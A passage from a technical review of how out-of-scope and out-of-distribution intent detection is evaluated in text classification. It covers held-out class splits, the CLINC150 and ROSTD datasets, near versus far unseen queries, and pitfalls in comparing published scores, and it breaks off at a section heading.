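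SNIPS has only seven intents, too few for the percentages to mean much. A quarter of seven is 1.75, so the 25% setting uses two known intents, or 29%. In that setting, Lin and Xu's MSP baseline, which rejected a request when its top probability fell below 0.5, had an F1 of 0.0% for unknown intents. Two probabilities that add up to one cannot both be below 0.5, so with two known intents this detector can never reject anything, whatever the classifier has learned. The score is therefore no evidence that the probabilities themselves were useless.

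Some intents in ATIS have many more examples than others. Lin and Xu therefore made larger intents more likely to be selected as known classes, so smaller ones are treated as unseen more often than under uniform random selection.

The known-class ratio is also ambiguous when classes differ in size. Researchers normally count classes, as Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) do in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, where the "known intent ratio" is the number of known intents divided by the number of all intents. One could instead use the share of training texts that belong to known classes. The two ratios are nearly equal on SNIPS, where each intent has about 1,870 training requests, but they can differ widely on Reuters. For the *kFolden* test sets, Li and colleagues took the ten most frequent Reuters subjects and, in one version, kept only company earnings and acquisitions as known classes. These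 are 20% of the subjects, but they supply 4,432 of the 7,022 training stories, or 63%.

### Fixed splits

Some researchers choose the known classes once and publish their choice. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* uses five HuffPost news classes and the first four DBPedia classes by number. *DeepLens* (2023) reuses the DBPedia split and names the four known classes as company, educational institution, artist and athlete. The ten unseen classes include office holder, village, plant and film. Its test sample has 300 texts from known classes and 700 from unseen ones. A BERT classifier with 98.5% accuracy on known classes got 28% of this sample right. It had no option to reject texts, so it could not have scored more than 30%.

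A fixed split lets everyone test on the same data, but a method may do well or badly because of that one choice of classes. The dataset's name alone does not identify the split. *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* (2023) also uses HuffPost news, but with politics and entertainment as the known classes and business as the unseen one, so its scores are not comparable with those for the five-class split.

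Li and colleagues kept all four AG News classes (world, sports, business, and science and technology) as known and took the unseen classes from other sections of the AG Corpus, the larger collection behind AG News. In the AGNews-FM version, these sections are entertainment, health, music feeds and top stories. "Top stories" describes how prominent an article is, not what it is about, so a report on a cup final could count as unseen, and a system that reasonably labelled it "sports" would be marked wrong. Their Yahoo! Answers set is closer to the usual protocol, with five of the ten categories known, among them health and sports, and the other five unseen, among them politics and family.

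Published splits can also contain mistakes. For the version of Reuters with five known and five unseen subjects, the *kFolden* paper lists grain, interest and money-fx (foreign exchange) as both known and unseen. This is probably a misprint, but a test set rebuilt from that list would require a detector to reject three classes it was trained to accept.

Held-out classes can also be chosen by meaning. *Text Meets Topology* (2025), which deals with documents linked in networks, uses a language model to pick them from the list of classes. The prompt specifies classes that are either similar to the remaining ones or as different from them as possible, and this choice can change the results considerably.

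### Adding out-of-scope queries to held-out intents

Much of the later work on intents uses three datasets. StackOverflow has 20 classes of 1,000 short technical texts each. BANKING77 has 13,083 customer queries in 77 closely related banking intents, so the 25% setting leaves 19 known intents and 58 held-out ones. CLINC150 covers 150 intents in ten domains and adds 1,200 out-of-scope queries, which its creators collected to match none of the 150.

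In *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021) held out CLINC150 intents in the usual way, then added all 1,200 out-of-scope queries to the test set under the same "unknown" label. With 25% of the intents known, the test set has 1,140 queries from the 38 known intents, 3,360 from the 112 held-out intents and the 1,200 out-of-scope queries, so four fifths of it is unseen. A version of their classifier trained without any examples of an unknown class could not reject queries, and its accuracy was 19.8%, just under the 20% of queries that came from known intents.

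In this design, the mix of queries in the unknown class changes with the share of intents that are known. The number of out-of-scope queries stays at 1,200, while the number of held-out queries shrinks as more intents become known. Out-of-scope queries make up 26% of the unseen queries when 25% of intents are known, 35% at 50%, and about half at 75%. A single F1 score for the unknown class covers both kinds of query, so a system's result at 75% depends much more on the out-of-scope queries than its result at 25% does.

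Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification*, added the same 1,200 CLINC150 queries to the test sets of StackOverflow and BANKING77. When 25% of the intents are known, the BANKING77 test set then has 760 queries from known intents, 2,320 from held-out banking intents and 1,200 from CLINC150. The held-out banking queries share their source and subject with the known ones, but the CLINC150 queries come from another dataset, so a detector can pick up a background shift as well as a semantic one. Scores on these enlarged test sets are hard to compare with scores on held-out intents alone.

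Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, keep all 150 CLINC150 intents as known classes rather than holding some out, and use only the out-of-scope queries as unseen inputs. A CLINC150 score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also specifies which queries it treats as unknown.

The table below lists the main datasets and the rules for dividing them. Sizes are for training, validation and test data. They are counted before any classes are removed, except in rows that separate known from unseen texts. The figures for SNIPS and ATIS come from Lin and Xu, those for the other four intent datasets from Zhan and colleagues, and those for AG News and Yahoo! Answers from Li and colleagues. M-CID-EN is a set of English queries about Covid-19.

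| Dataset | Classes | Training / validation / test texts | Rule for choosing known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 topics | About 12,000 / 2,000 / 6,000 | Random 25%, 50% or 75% |
| Amazon reviews | 50 product types | 35,000 / none / 15,000 | Random 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes in the test |
| Reuters, 52 subjects | 52 topics | Just over 9,000 in total | 40 known, 12 held out |
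| HuffPost news | 41 topics | 30,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 in the version with two known classes | Five most frequent, or politics and entertainment |
| DBPedia | 14 topics | Test sample of 300 known and 700 unseen in *DeepLens* | First four by number |
| AG News with AG Corpus (AGNews-FL) | 4 known and 4 unseen topics | 116,000 / 4,000 known and 4,000 unseen / 4,000 known and 4,000 unseen | All AG News classes known, unseen ones from the wider corpus |
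| Yahoo! Answers | 10 topics | 680,000 / 20,000 known and 20,000 unseen / 25,000 known and 25,000 unseen | Five named categories |
| SNIPS | 7 intents | 13,084 / 700 / 700 | Random, with larger classes more likely |
| ATIS | 18 intents | 4,978 / 500 / 893 | Random, with larger classes more likely |
| StackOverflow | 20 classes | 12,000 / 2,000 / 6,000 | Random 25%, 50% or 75% |
| BANKING77 | 77 intents | 9,003 / 1,000 / 3,080 | Random 25%, 50% or 75% |
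| CLINC150 | 150 intents | 15,000 / 3,000 / 4,500, plus 1,200 out-of-scope queries in the test | Random 25%, 50% or 75% |
| M-CID-EN | 16 intents | 1,258 / 148 / 339 | Random 25%, 50% or 75% |

### Why researchers hold out classes

The protocol takes little work because it reuses texts that have already been collected and labelled. The Amazon reviews alone provide 15,000 test texts. Researchers still have the original labels of the texts marked "unknown", so they can look up which held-out classes a system tends to accept and which known classes it confuses them with. For example, they can see whether a bank's assistant answers questions about exchange fees as if they were about exchange rates.

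Held-out texts also come from the same source as the known ones and have similar length, style and vocabulary. This limits background shift but does not remove it.

Researchers can repeat the test with other classes held out. They can also reproduce a random draw of classes exactly if they know the seed, the number that starts the random generator. Zawbaa and colleagues took their seeds from TEXTOIR, a software platform for intent detection, so that their known intents would match those of earlier experiments. Researchers can also adjust the difficulty. *DROID* (2025) varies both the known-class ratio and the share of training texts that have labels.

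### Keeping held-out classes out of validation

A held-out class is only partly unseen if researchers use its texts to tune the detector. Shu and colleagues removed such texts from their validation set. Li and colleagues built a second validation set from the same unseen classes as the test set, and used it to choose the temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens the classifier's probabilities, for one of their detectors. The two sets contain different texts, but a temperature that suits validation articles from the unseen classes of health and entertainment has an advantage on test articles from the same classes.

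Xu and colleagues used some out-of-scope samples in validation to set the width of the region around the known intents that their detector accepts. They argue that this does not affect the outcome because the validation samples are distributed differently from the out-of-scope test samples. Even so, they tuned their detector using information about unseen inputs that would not be available when tuning only on known classes.

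Erlygin and Zaytsev's authorship test avoids the problem by using different unseen classes for validation and testing. Each author is a class, and the system must match a document to a known author or reject it. They trained their network on 4,000 authors and set aside two further groups of 200, one for validation and one for testing, each with 100 known and 100 unknown authors. A dataset with only four news topics has too few classes for this design.

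### The protocol in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the protocol widely. *DROID* and Xu and colleagues both test on CLINC150, BANKING77 and StackOverflow with 25%, 50% and 75% of the intents known. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) uses the same datasets and percentages, calling the percentages "openness", and averages three runs, whereas Fei and Liu averaged ten. Erlygin and Zaytsev say the standard protocol for the topic datasets Yahoo! Answers, AG News and DBPedia is to treat some classes as known and the rest as unknown.

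The convention makes it easy to reuse old results. *DROID* reports the same StackOverflow scores as Xu and colleagues for ADB, an earlier detector, with F1 on unknown classes of 90.96%, 87.70% and 74.10% at the three ratios. Separate training runs are unlikely to agree this closely, so the two papers probably took the figures from a common source. Reused scores can be compared fairly with new ones only if both come from the same data splits, which may not always be the case here. Xu and colleagues report dividing every dataset 6:1:3 into training, validation and test data. This is the usual division for StackOverflow, but the usual BANKING77 division puts about 69% of the queries in training. Their own BANKING77 results may therefore come from a different test set than the results they are compared with.

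With a large language model, researchers can hold out a class by leaving it off the list of labels in the prompt. *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (2025) gives a model 19 of the BANKING77 intents and a customer's request, and asks for one of the 19 labels or an "unknown" label. The prompt also contains either five training examples or none. In the sample request, a customer wants help working out an exchange fee. The list includes "exchange_rate" and "exchange_via_app", so the model has to decide whether the request belongs to one of these or to an intent missing from the list.

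## Out-of-scope queries written for the purpose

A held-out class has a name, a definition and plenty of examples, unlike many of the requests that reach a working assistant. Some researchers therefore keep every class of a dataset as known and pay people to write queries that belong to none of them. In 2019, Larson and colleagues presented CLINC150, and Gangal, Arora and colleagues presented ROSTD ("Real Out-of-Domain Sentences From Task-oriented Dialog") in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*. Both teams preferred written queries to held-out classes, and the ROSTD team also concluded that written queries were harder to detect.

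### Collecting the CLINC150 queries

Larson and colleagues began with "scoping tasks", in which crowd workers wrote questions and commands on a given subject as they would say them to an artificial assistant. The researchers sorted the results by hand into intents. To get more examples of each intent, they then asked workers to rephrase queries or to write what they would say in a particular situation. Each task paid $0.20. Each intent has 100 training queries, about as many as a team with a small budget could collect, plus 20 for validation and 30 for testing.

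Workers wrote some of the out-of-scope queries for one of the 150 intents, but the queries matched none of them. They wrote the others in the same kinds of task, using prompts based on subjects found on Quora, Wikipedia and other sites. No prompt supplied more than four queries, so no single subject could dominate. Because the tasks were similar, the out-of-scope queries resemble the supported ones in style and often in subject. For example, the assistant can text the user's mother, but "create a contact labeled mom" is out of scope.

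Only about 69% of the queries that workers wrote for the out-of-scope prompts were out of scope. The 150 intents range from banking and travel to cooking and small talk, so a worker who doesn't know the full list can easily ask for something on it. Someone who knows the list then has to check every query, which makes the data expensive.

Some labeling errors got past the checks. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) examined the worst mistakes of their best detector on CLINC150 and traced many to wrong labels in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*. One query labeled out-of-scope asks for today's weather forecast, although weather is among the 150 intents, so a system that classifies it correctly is marked wrong.

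Larson and colleagues also had to keep the training and test queries from being too alike. A worker who writes several balance requests may phrase them similarly, and a classifier trained on some of them will easily classify the rest. They therefore put all of a worker's in-scope queries in the same split (training, validation or test). They divided the out-of-scope queries by prompt instead, which keeps the queries from one prompt together but allows the same worker to appear in both training and test data. Of the 1,200 out-of-scope queries, 100 are for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

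### Three baselines and their results

Larson and colleagues tried three ways of rejecting queries:

- **An extra class.** The classifier learns a 151st intent from the out-of-scope training queries.
- **A threshold.** The classifier learns only the 150 intents, and the system rejects queries with a low MSP. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best validation score, counting out-of-scope as one more intent.
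- **Two stages.** One classifier decides whether a query is in scope, and another assigns an intent to the queries that pass.

The researchers also made a version of the dataset, called OOS+, with 250 out-of-scope training queries instead of 100. Even then, the first classifier in the two-stage system would be trained on 15,000 supported queries and only 250 unsupported ones. To reduce this imbalance, they either cut the supported queries to 1,000 or added 14,750 sentences from Wikipedia to the unsupported examples.

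The table gives some of the results as percentages. Rasa is a platform for building assistants, and MLP is a small neural network that takes sentence vectors from a pretrained model as input.

| Classifier | Method | Out-of-scope training texts | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Extra class | 100 queries | 96.9 | 40.3 |
| BERT | Threshold | None | 96.2 | 52.3 |
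| BERT | Extra class | 250 queries | 96.7 | 59.2 |
| BERT | Two stages, fewer supported queries | 250 queries | 94.4 | 46.5 |
| BERT | Two stages, with Wikipedia | 250 queries and 14,750 sentences | 96.0 | 40.4 |
| MLP | Two stages, fewer supported queries | 250 queries | 90.1 | 52.8 |
| MLP | Two stages, with Wikipedia | 250 queries and 14,750 sentences | 92.9 | 32.4 |
| Rasa | Extra class | 100 queries | 91.5 | 45.3 |
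| Rasa | Extra class | 250 queries | 90.9 | 66.0 |

When trained with an extra class for unsupported queries, BERT identifies the intent of 96.9% of supported queries but rejects only 40.3% of the 1,000 unsupported ones. The extra class is much harder to learn than the others because its 100 training examples have to represent every kind of unsupported request, not just one intent. Using a threshold instead, which requires no unsupported examples in training, raises the share of unsupported queries rejected to 52.3% and lowers accuracy on supported queries by less than a percentage point.

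Training on more out-of-scope examples improves recall. Rasa achieves the highest recall in the study, 66.0%, with 250 out-of-scope examples, though it misclassifies about 9% of supported queries. Larson and colleagues also halved the number of supported training queries while keeping the out-of-scope ones unchanged. Rasa's recall with an extra class rose from 45.3% to 55.0%, and they conclude that the ratio of out-of-scope to supported examples matters. But recall for BERT, the strongest classifier, rose only from 40.3% to 40.9%, so the number and variety of out-of-scope examples probably matter more than the ratio for that classifier.

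The Wikipedia sentences raised recall for three simpler classifiers but lowered it for the stronger ones, BERT and the MLP, with a drop of 20 points for the MLP. Encyclopaedia sentences look nothing like requests to an assistant, so a network can learn to reject them by their style without learning much about unsupported requests.

The thresholds were unreliable too. When the training data shrank to 50 queries per intent, BERT's recall rose from 52.3% to 58.9%, but Rasa's fell from 31.2% to 1.0%.

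These low figures partly reflect the systems' choice of threshold. Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the 150 intents, used MSP as the detection score, and obtained an AUROC of 97.1% on the same 1,000 test queries. The threshold that catches 95% of the out-of-scope queries wrongly rejects 11.6% of the supported ones. So a classifier of this type ranks the queries well, but with a threshold chosen for the best overall validation score, it can still accept many out-of-scope queries. These make up 100 of the 3,100 validation queries and 1,000 of the 5,500 test queries, so missing them lowers the overall score much less in validation than in testing.

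### The case against held-out classes

Larson and colleagues object that held-out classes are few, coherent and substantially different from the known ones. Their queries cover a wide range of requests, often on the same subjects as the supported intents, and are meant to be what people would ask if they only partly knew what the assistant could do. Gangal and colleagues add that held-out texts are not genuinely OOD and that the SNIPS test set is small, with 700 queries.

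Some of this applies better to SNIPS than to held-out classes in general. The 58 BANKING77 intents held out in the 25% setting all concern banking, so they are numerous and close to the known ones. Coherence is still a problem there, because a detector that mistakes one held-out intent for a known one can get all 40 of its test queries wrong. The score therefore depends heavily on how a limited number of intents happen to relate to each other. In CLINC150, by contrast, a prompt accounts for at most four queries.

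Purpose-written queries have drawbacks too. Their only label is "out-of-scope", so a developer who wants to know which kinds a classifier misses has to read them. They were also invented by people paid to imagine using an assistant, whereas *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses queries logged from a deployed system.

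### The annotation rules of ROSTD

Gangal and colleagues started from an existing collection of about 43,000 English requests, such as to set an alarm or check the weather, and treated its 12 intents as known. Annotators from English-speaking countries then wrote new sentences outside those intents. The researchers gave them five examples of each intent to avoid, with more available in a menu. The new sentences had to be grammatical and make sense, since gibberish would have made the test trivial.

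Two other annotators judged each sentence. The researchers kept it if both considered it OOD and removed it if both considered it ID. A third annotator settled disagreements. The researchers also removed sentences shorter than three words. About 4,590 sentences remained, nearly four times the number of out-of-scope texts in CLINC150.

They then sorted the sentences into six overlapping categories. About 34% are underspecified queries, such as "On what website can I order medication?", and 28% are subjective questions, such as what colour goes with navy blue. Others ask for actions the assistant cannot perform, such as making a pot of coffee, or for facts it could know only if it remembered the user's past. Some are statements, such as "all Star Wars movie are great", whose grammatical error suggests that the grammar rule was not strictly enforced.

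The annotators' instructions probably made many of the sentences easier to detect. Someone told to avoid a list of requests about alarms and weather will tend to write about something unrelated. The CLINC150 workers were not steered away from the supported intents, which wasted nearly a third of their work but produced queries close to those intents.

### Are written queries harder to detect?

Gangal and colleagues tested the same detectors on ROSTD and on SNIPS with held-out intents, and concluded that ROSTD was more challenging. For the SNIPS test, they kept enough intents to cover at least 75% of the training queries. The seven intents are nearly equal in size, so five cover only about 71%. Taken literally, the rule requires keeping six intents, which leaves only one as the unseen class. The researchers averaged their results over five random choices of intents.

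The table shows the AUROC of some of their detectors as a percentage. The local outlier factor compares the density of texts around a given text with the density around its nearest neighbours. Training the classifier with margin loss pushes the classes further apart.

| Detection score | ROSTD | SNIPS, 75% known |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.8 | 93.5 |
| Difference from equal class probabilities | 76.9 | 94.5 |
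| Difference from the class frequencies in training | 95.8 | 94.5 |
| Local outlier factor | 81.4 | 79.7 |
| Local outlier factor with margin loss | 95.6 | 90.4 |
| Likelihood under a language model | 95.4 | 81.7 |
| Likelihood under a generative classifier | 97.4 | 85.2 |

MSP scores 23 points lower on ROSTD than on SNIPS, but ten of the 14 detectors in the full comparison have a higher AUROC on ROSTD, and one of the other four is behind by less than half a point. This suggests that written queries are not simply harder to detect. The local outlier factor with margin loss, for example, scores 95.6% on ROSTD and 90.4% on SNIPS. The best result on ROSTD, 98.2%, is also higher than the best on SNIPS, 95.8%.

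The second and third rows of the table suggest why MSP did poorly. Both scores measure how far the classifier's probabilities are from a reference, and treat a text as OOD if they are close to it. One score uses equal probabilities for all classes as its reference, and the other uses each class's share of the training data. Changing only the reference raises the AUROC on ROSTD from 76.9% to 95.8%.

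Suppose that 80% of the banking assistant's training requests ask for a balance, 15% ask for a transfer and 5% report a lost card. Given a meaningless text, a classifier may fall back on these frequencies and give balance a probability of 80%. For a real but oddly worded report of a lost card, it might give lost card 60%, balance 30% and transfer 10%. MSP then wrongly ranks the lost card report as more likely to be out of scope than the meaningless text. The score that uses class frequencies ranks them correctly, because only the meaningless text has probabilities that exactly match those frequencies.

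Gangal and colleagues expected this variant to help when classes differ in size. On SNIPS, whose intents are evenly sized, using class frequencies as the reference gives about the same score as using equal probabilities. On ROSTD, switching to class frequencies raises the score from 18 points below that of SNIPS to slightly above it. This suggests that imbalance among the known classes, which is unrelated to who wrote the unseen queries, explains much of ROSTD's apparent difficulty. Training the same classifier on classes of equal size would test this more directly.

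Imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because other classifiers perform well despite it. Podolskiy and colleagues compared several kinds of classifier on ROSTD, CLINC150 and SNIPS, with ten runs per result. The table gives the AUROC of MSP. An LSTM, which Gangal and colleagues used for their MSP results, processes a text word by word. A bag-of-words classifier ignores word order, and a CNN detects short patterns of words.

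| Classifier | ROSTD | CLINC150 | SNIPS, about 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 73.7 | 90.9 | 81.7 |
| Bag of words | 94.2 | 91.5 | 92.4 |
| CNN | 95.2 | 94.1 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa | 99.3 | 97.1 | 95.3 |

ROSTD is the hardest of the three datasets for the LSTM and the easiest for every other classifier. Even a bag-of-words classifier trained on the same unequal classes reaches 94.2% without any correction, so the LSTM's low MSP score comes from the combination of unequal classes and that type of network. The LSTM's results were also unstable, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points on ROSTD. For RoBERTa, the held-out SNIPS intents are the hardest, but that ranking is also uncertain because the SNIPS score varies a lot with which intents are held out.

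ROSTD may be easy because its OOD sentences and ID requests come from different writers with different instructions, so there is probably a background shift as well as a semantic one. Larson and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in CLINC150. Two results fit the background-shift explanation. A plain language model, which ignores the class labels, has an AUROC of 95.4% on ROSTD but only 81.7% on SNIPS, where the held-out queries come from the same source as the rest. Chen and colleagues also found that perplexity beat MSP on ROSTD.

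SNIPS also represents held-out classes poorly. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) gave 41 small language models the list of intents and no examples. The models averaged 81% accuracy on SNIPS and 47% on CLINC150. On SNIPS, 32 of them scored above 80%, including some that did badly on most other datasets. The SNIPS intents are so easy to tell apart that results on them are weak evidence of how a detector would handle a held-out banking intent.

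A fairer comparison would hold out some CLINC150 intents, as Zhan and colleagues did, but score the queries from those intents separately from the queries written to be out of scope. The known intents and the classifier would then be the same for both sets of queries.

### CLINC150 results in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems do much better than the 2019 baselines on the original task, in which all 150 intents are known and only the written queries are unseen. Alekseev, Solomatin and colleagues (2025) describe AutoIntent, a tool that automatically selects a classifier and tunes its rejection threshold. It achieves an F1 of 76.8% on out-of-scope queries and an in-scope accuracy of 96.1%. AutoGluon, a similar tool that they gave an extra out-of-scope class, achieves an F1 of only 48.5%, with nearly the same in-scope accuracy (95.8%). Alekseev and colleagues credit the tuned threshold for the higher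 F1, although the two tools also use different classifiers.

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, found that a general language model detected more out-of-scope queries than a fine-tuned classifier. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the list of 150 intents and the option to answer that a query was out of scope, but no training examples. They fine-tuned the classifier, a RoBERTa model, on the whole training set, including 250 out-of-scope queries.

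| System | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | Out-of-scope F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no examples | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.0 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96.0 | 58.1 | 73.0 |

Claude's recall on unsupported queries is almost 20 points above the best 2019 result, though it still accepts 144 of the 1,000. It also makes more mistakes than RoBERTa on supported queries, so the two systems are statistically tied over all 5,500 test queries, at 88.5% for Claude and 89.1% for RoBERTa.

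Together, the recall and F1 figures imply that RoBERTa wrongly rejected only about 11 of the 4,500 supported queries, while Claude rejected about 160. RoBERTa hardly ever uses its extra class, so its low recall does not prove that it cannot tell the two kinds of query apart. Podolskiy and colleagues found in 2021 that RoBERTa could catch 95% of the out-of-scope queries while rejecting 6.8% of the supported ones, when they scored each query by its distance from the nearest known intent. That gives an F1 of about 84%, close to Claude's. But they set the threshold for this score using the test queries themselves, and a developer would have to choose one in advance. Claude needed neither a threshold nor labelled data, which is an advantage for a new assistant. Rodrigues and Vas tested no other language model and expect larger ones to give different figures.

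Higher scores on CLINC150 come from tests that also hold out intents. *DROID* reports an F1 on unknown queries of 98.6%, 96.5% and 92.5% when 25%, 50% and 75% of the intents are known. With 25% known, four fifths of the test queries are unknown, so a system that rejected everything would have an F1 of 89%. It would score about 58% with 75% known, and 31% on the original test, where 1,000 of the 5,500 queries are out of scope. The 98.6% is therefore not evidence that DROID detects purpose-written out-of-scope queries better than Claude does.

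Xu and colleagues report 95.0%, 92.0% and 87.1% at the same three ratios, using boundaries around several clusters of training queries for each intent. At the 75% ratio, their average F1 on the known intents is 66.3%, well below the MSP baseline's 83.7% in the same comparison. They attribute this low score to the separate models that assign an intent to each accepted query, and suggest replacing those models.

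CLINC150's out-of-scope queries have also begun to appear in research on discovering classes. *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) uses language models to sort unlabelled texts into groups, and keeps the 1,000 out-of-scope queries, which some earlier work had removed, as a "none" group. Given the approximate number of intents, the system formed 151 groups and grouped 93% of the texts correctly. Even if it made no mistakes on supported queries, it must have handled at least about 60% of the out-of-scope ones correctly. Without that hint, it formed 177 groups and its accuracy fell to 80%, perhaps because it put some of the out-of-scope queries in separate groups. Under CLINC150's labels, that is an error, but a developer looking for new intents to support might find those groups useful.

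## How similar the unseen classes are to the known ones

A detector's performance depends on which classes it has to reject. It also depends on which classes it knows, because many classifiers learn the boundary of a class by comparing it with the other known classes. Fei and Liu noticed this second effect when several other methods beat theirs, cbsSVM, in tests where only two of ten newsgroups were known. To find out why, they kept one known newsgroup the same and changed the other.

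### How a similar known class helps

The group kept was comp.windows.x, a newsgroup about the X Window System, a graphical display system for Unix computers. The test posts always came from the same ten groups, so eight were unknown each time. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Second known group | Precision on comp.windows.x | Recall on comp.windows.x | Recall on unknown posts |
|---|---|---|---|
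| comp.os.ms-windows.misc | 41.8 | 87.7 | 51.3 |
| comp.graphics | 38.0 | 85.0 | 48.2 |
| comp.sys.mac.hardware | 28.6 | 97.2 | 35.6 |
| misc.forsale | 24.4 | 95.9 | 20.1 |
| rec.motorcycles | 26.0 | 96.3 | 16.8 |
| rec.autos | 22.6 | 97.9 | 16.2 |

The system rejected 51.3% of the unknown posts when the second known class was a group about Microsoft Windows, but only 16.2% when it was a group about cars.

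Fei and Liu attribute the difference to how cbsSVM sets its boundaries. It surrounds each known class with a sphere and rejects any text outside all the spheres. The radius of each sphere depends on how far away the other known classes are. Suppose posts about the X Window System lie up to 2 units from their centre, while posts about Microsoft Windows start at 4 units and posts about cars at 10. A boundary midway between the two known classes is 3 units from the centre if the other class is Microsoft Windows, but 6 units if it is cars. An unknown post about computer graphics at 5 units falls outside the 3-unit boundary but inside the 6-unit one.

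The tighter boundary lowers recall on comp.windows.x itself from 97.9% to 87.7%. Making the Microsoft Windows group known also replaces its posts, which are probably hard to reject, with car posts in the unknown set. This change could explain part of the gain on unknown posts, but at most about 13 of the 35 points, because the other seven unknown groups stay the same and the one that changes supplies only about an eighth of the unknown posts.

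Fei and Liu repeated the experiment with rec.motorcycles as the fixed group. Recall on unknown posts was 47.0% when the second group was rec.autos and between 16.8% and 19.8% when it was one of four computing groups. The exception was alt.atheism, which gave a recall of 33.3% although it is no closer to motorcycles than computing is. Precision on rec.motorcycles was lowest in that test, at 19.4%, so the motorcycle boundary was as loose as the explanation predicts. The atheism class must therefore have accepted few unknown posts, which makes sense because five of the eight unknown groups were about computers.

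This effect is another reason scores change with the known-class ratio. The more classes a system knows, the more likely each of them is to have a similar class among the others. On the ten newsgroups, the macro-F1 of cbsSVM rose from 41.7% with two known groups to 76.9% with five, although the extra known classes also changed the test in other ways. At low ratios, scores depend heavily on whether the random draw includes two similar classes.

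### Near and far OOD

Later research has mostly varied how similar the unseen classes are to the known ones. Near OOD inputs closely resemble the known classes, while far OOD inputs clearly don't. For a banking assistant that supports balances, transfers and lost cards, a question about overdraft fees is near and a question about the weather is far. In the earlier ten-request example, the overall AUROC of 87.5% was the average of 100% for each of three unsupported requests and 50%, or chance, for the overdraft question, which was the nearest to the known classes.

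Papers draw the line between near and far unseen classes in different places. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for images, counts a dataset as near if it differs from the training data only by a semantic shift, and as far if the domain also clearly differs. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adds a category closer than near, "adjacent" OOD, in which the known and unseen inputs share as many features as possible, such as the same face with a different expression. A textual equivalent might be "How much is my water bill?" and "When is my water bill due?" The paper argues that existing near benchmarks offer too little assurance for applications where such overlap occurs.

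News benchmarks are just as inconsistent in how they categorize held-out topics. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023) takes the seven most popular classes of a news collection as known and counts the remaining classes as near OOD, along with tweets sorted by topic. Reviews of films, hotels and restaurants are far OOD, and a collection that includes texts in other languages is "distinct". *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* uses "near" for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and "far" for film reviews. It puts its held-out class, business news, in a third category that it describes as more challenging.

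The near sets in both papers also include texts that may belong to a known class. The second paper's known classes are politics and entertainment, yet a CNN report on an election counts as near OOD because it differs from the training data by a background shift. Under this benchmark, a classifier that labelled the report "politics" would be marked wrong even though that is its topic.

### Withholding intents that resemble the known ones

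*Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) introduces two datasets for testing near and far OOD with the same known classes. The first uses two of the ten domains in CLINC150, Banking and Credit cards, as separate assistants. From the 15 intents in each domain, the researchers withheld five that resemble some of the ten they kept, rather than five chosen at random. In Banking, for example, they kept requests for the amount of a bill (bill_balance) and withheld requests for its due date (bill_due). In Credit cards, they kept requests for a credit score and withheld requests for advice on improving it.

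The second dataset withholds 27 of BANKING77's 77 closely related intents, this time at random, and keeps 50.

Both datasets use CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries as the far set. Whether a query is near or far depends on which classes the assistant supports. Many of these queries resemble supported requests when an assistant covers all 150 intents, but not when it handles only banking. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of them and found that only four were related to banking and none to credit cards.

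The researchers fine-tuned five pretrained networks, including BERT and RoBERTa, on five or ten examples per known intent, and used MSP to reject queries. They chose thresholds that maximised the sum of accuracy on known intents, counting wrongly rejected queries as errors, and recall on unseen queries in the validation data. That data included queries from the withheld intents, so the near results may be somewhat better than a developer could expect for unanticipated intents. The table gives the test results for RoBERTa with five examples per intent, as percentages.

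| Known intents | Unseen queries | Accuracy on known intents | Recall on unseen queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 10 intents | Near | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Banking, 10 intents | Far | 83.8 | 97.0 |
| Credit cards, 10 intents | Near | 64.5 | 86.8 |
| Credit cards, 10 intents | Far | 81.2 | 96.7 |
| BANKING77, 50 intents | Near | 43.0 | 83.1 |
| BANKING77, 50 intents | Far | 62.1 | 93.9 |

The Banking result is the easiest to interpret because accuracy on known intents is the same in both tests. RoBERTa missed 3% of the far queries and 21.6% of the near ones, about seven times as many. In the other two cases, the system reached respectable recall on near queries by using a stricter threshold, which also rejected many supported requests. On BANKING77, it handled only 43% of supported requests correctly.

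Near queries can look easier than far ones if only recall is measured. In Banking, with five examples per intent, ELECTRA rejected 89.4% of near queries and 87.3% of far ones, and ALBERT also had slightly higher recall on near queries. But both networks were about ten points less accurate on known intents in the near test than in the far test. The average of accuracy and recall is higher in the far test for all 30 combinations of network, dataset and number of examples.

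For RoBERTa with five examples per intent, moving from near to far queries raised the same average by 9 points in Banking, 13 in Credit cards and 15 on BANKING77. On the near queries, the best of the five networks beat the worst by 11, 10 and 8 points. A paper that tested a weak network on far queries could therefore report a better score than one that tested a strong network on near queries. More training data did not reliably help on near queries. With ten examples per intent instead of five, RoBERTa's average rose by six points on BANKING77 but by less than half a point in Banking.

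### Why near queries get high confidence

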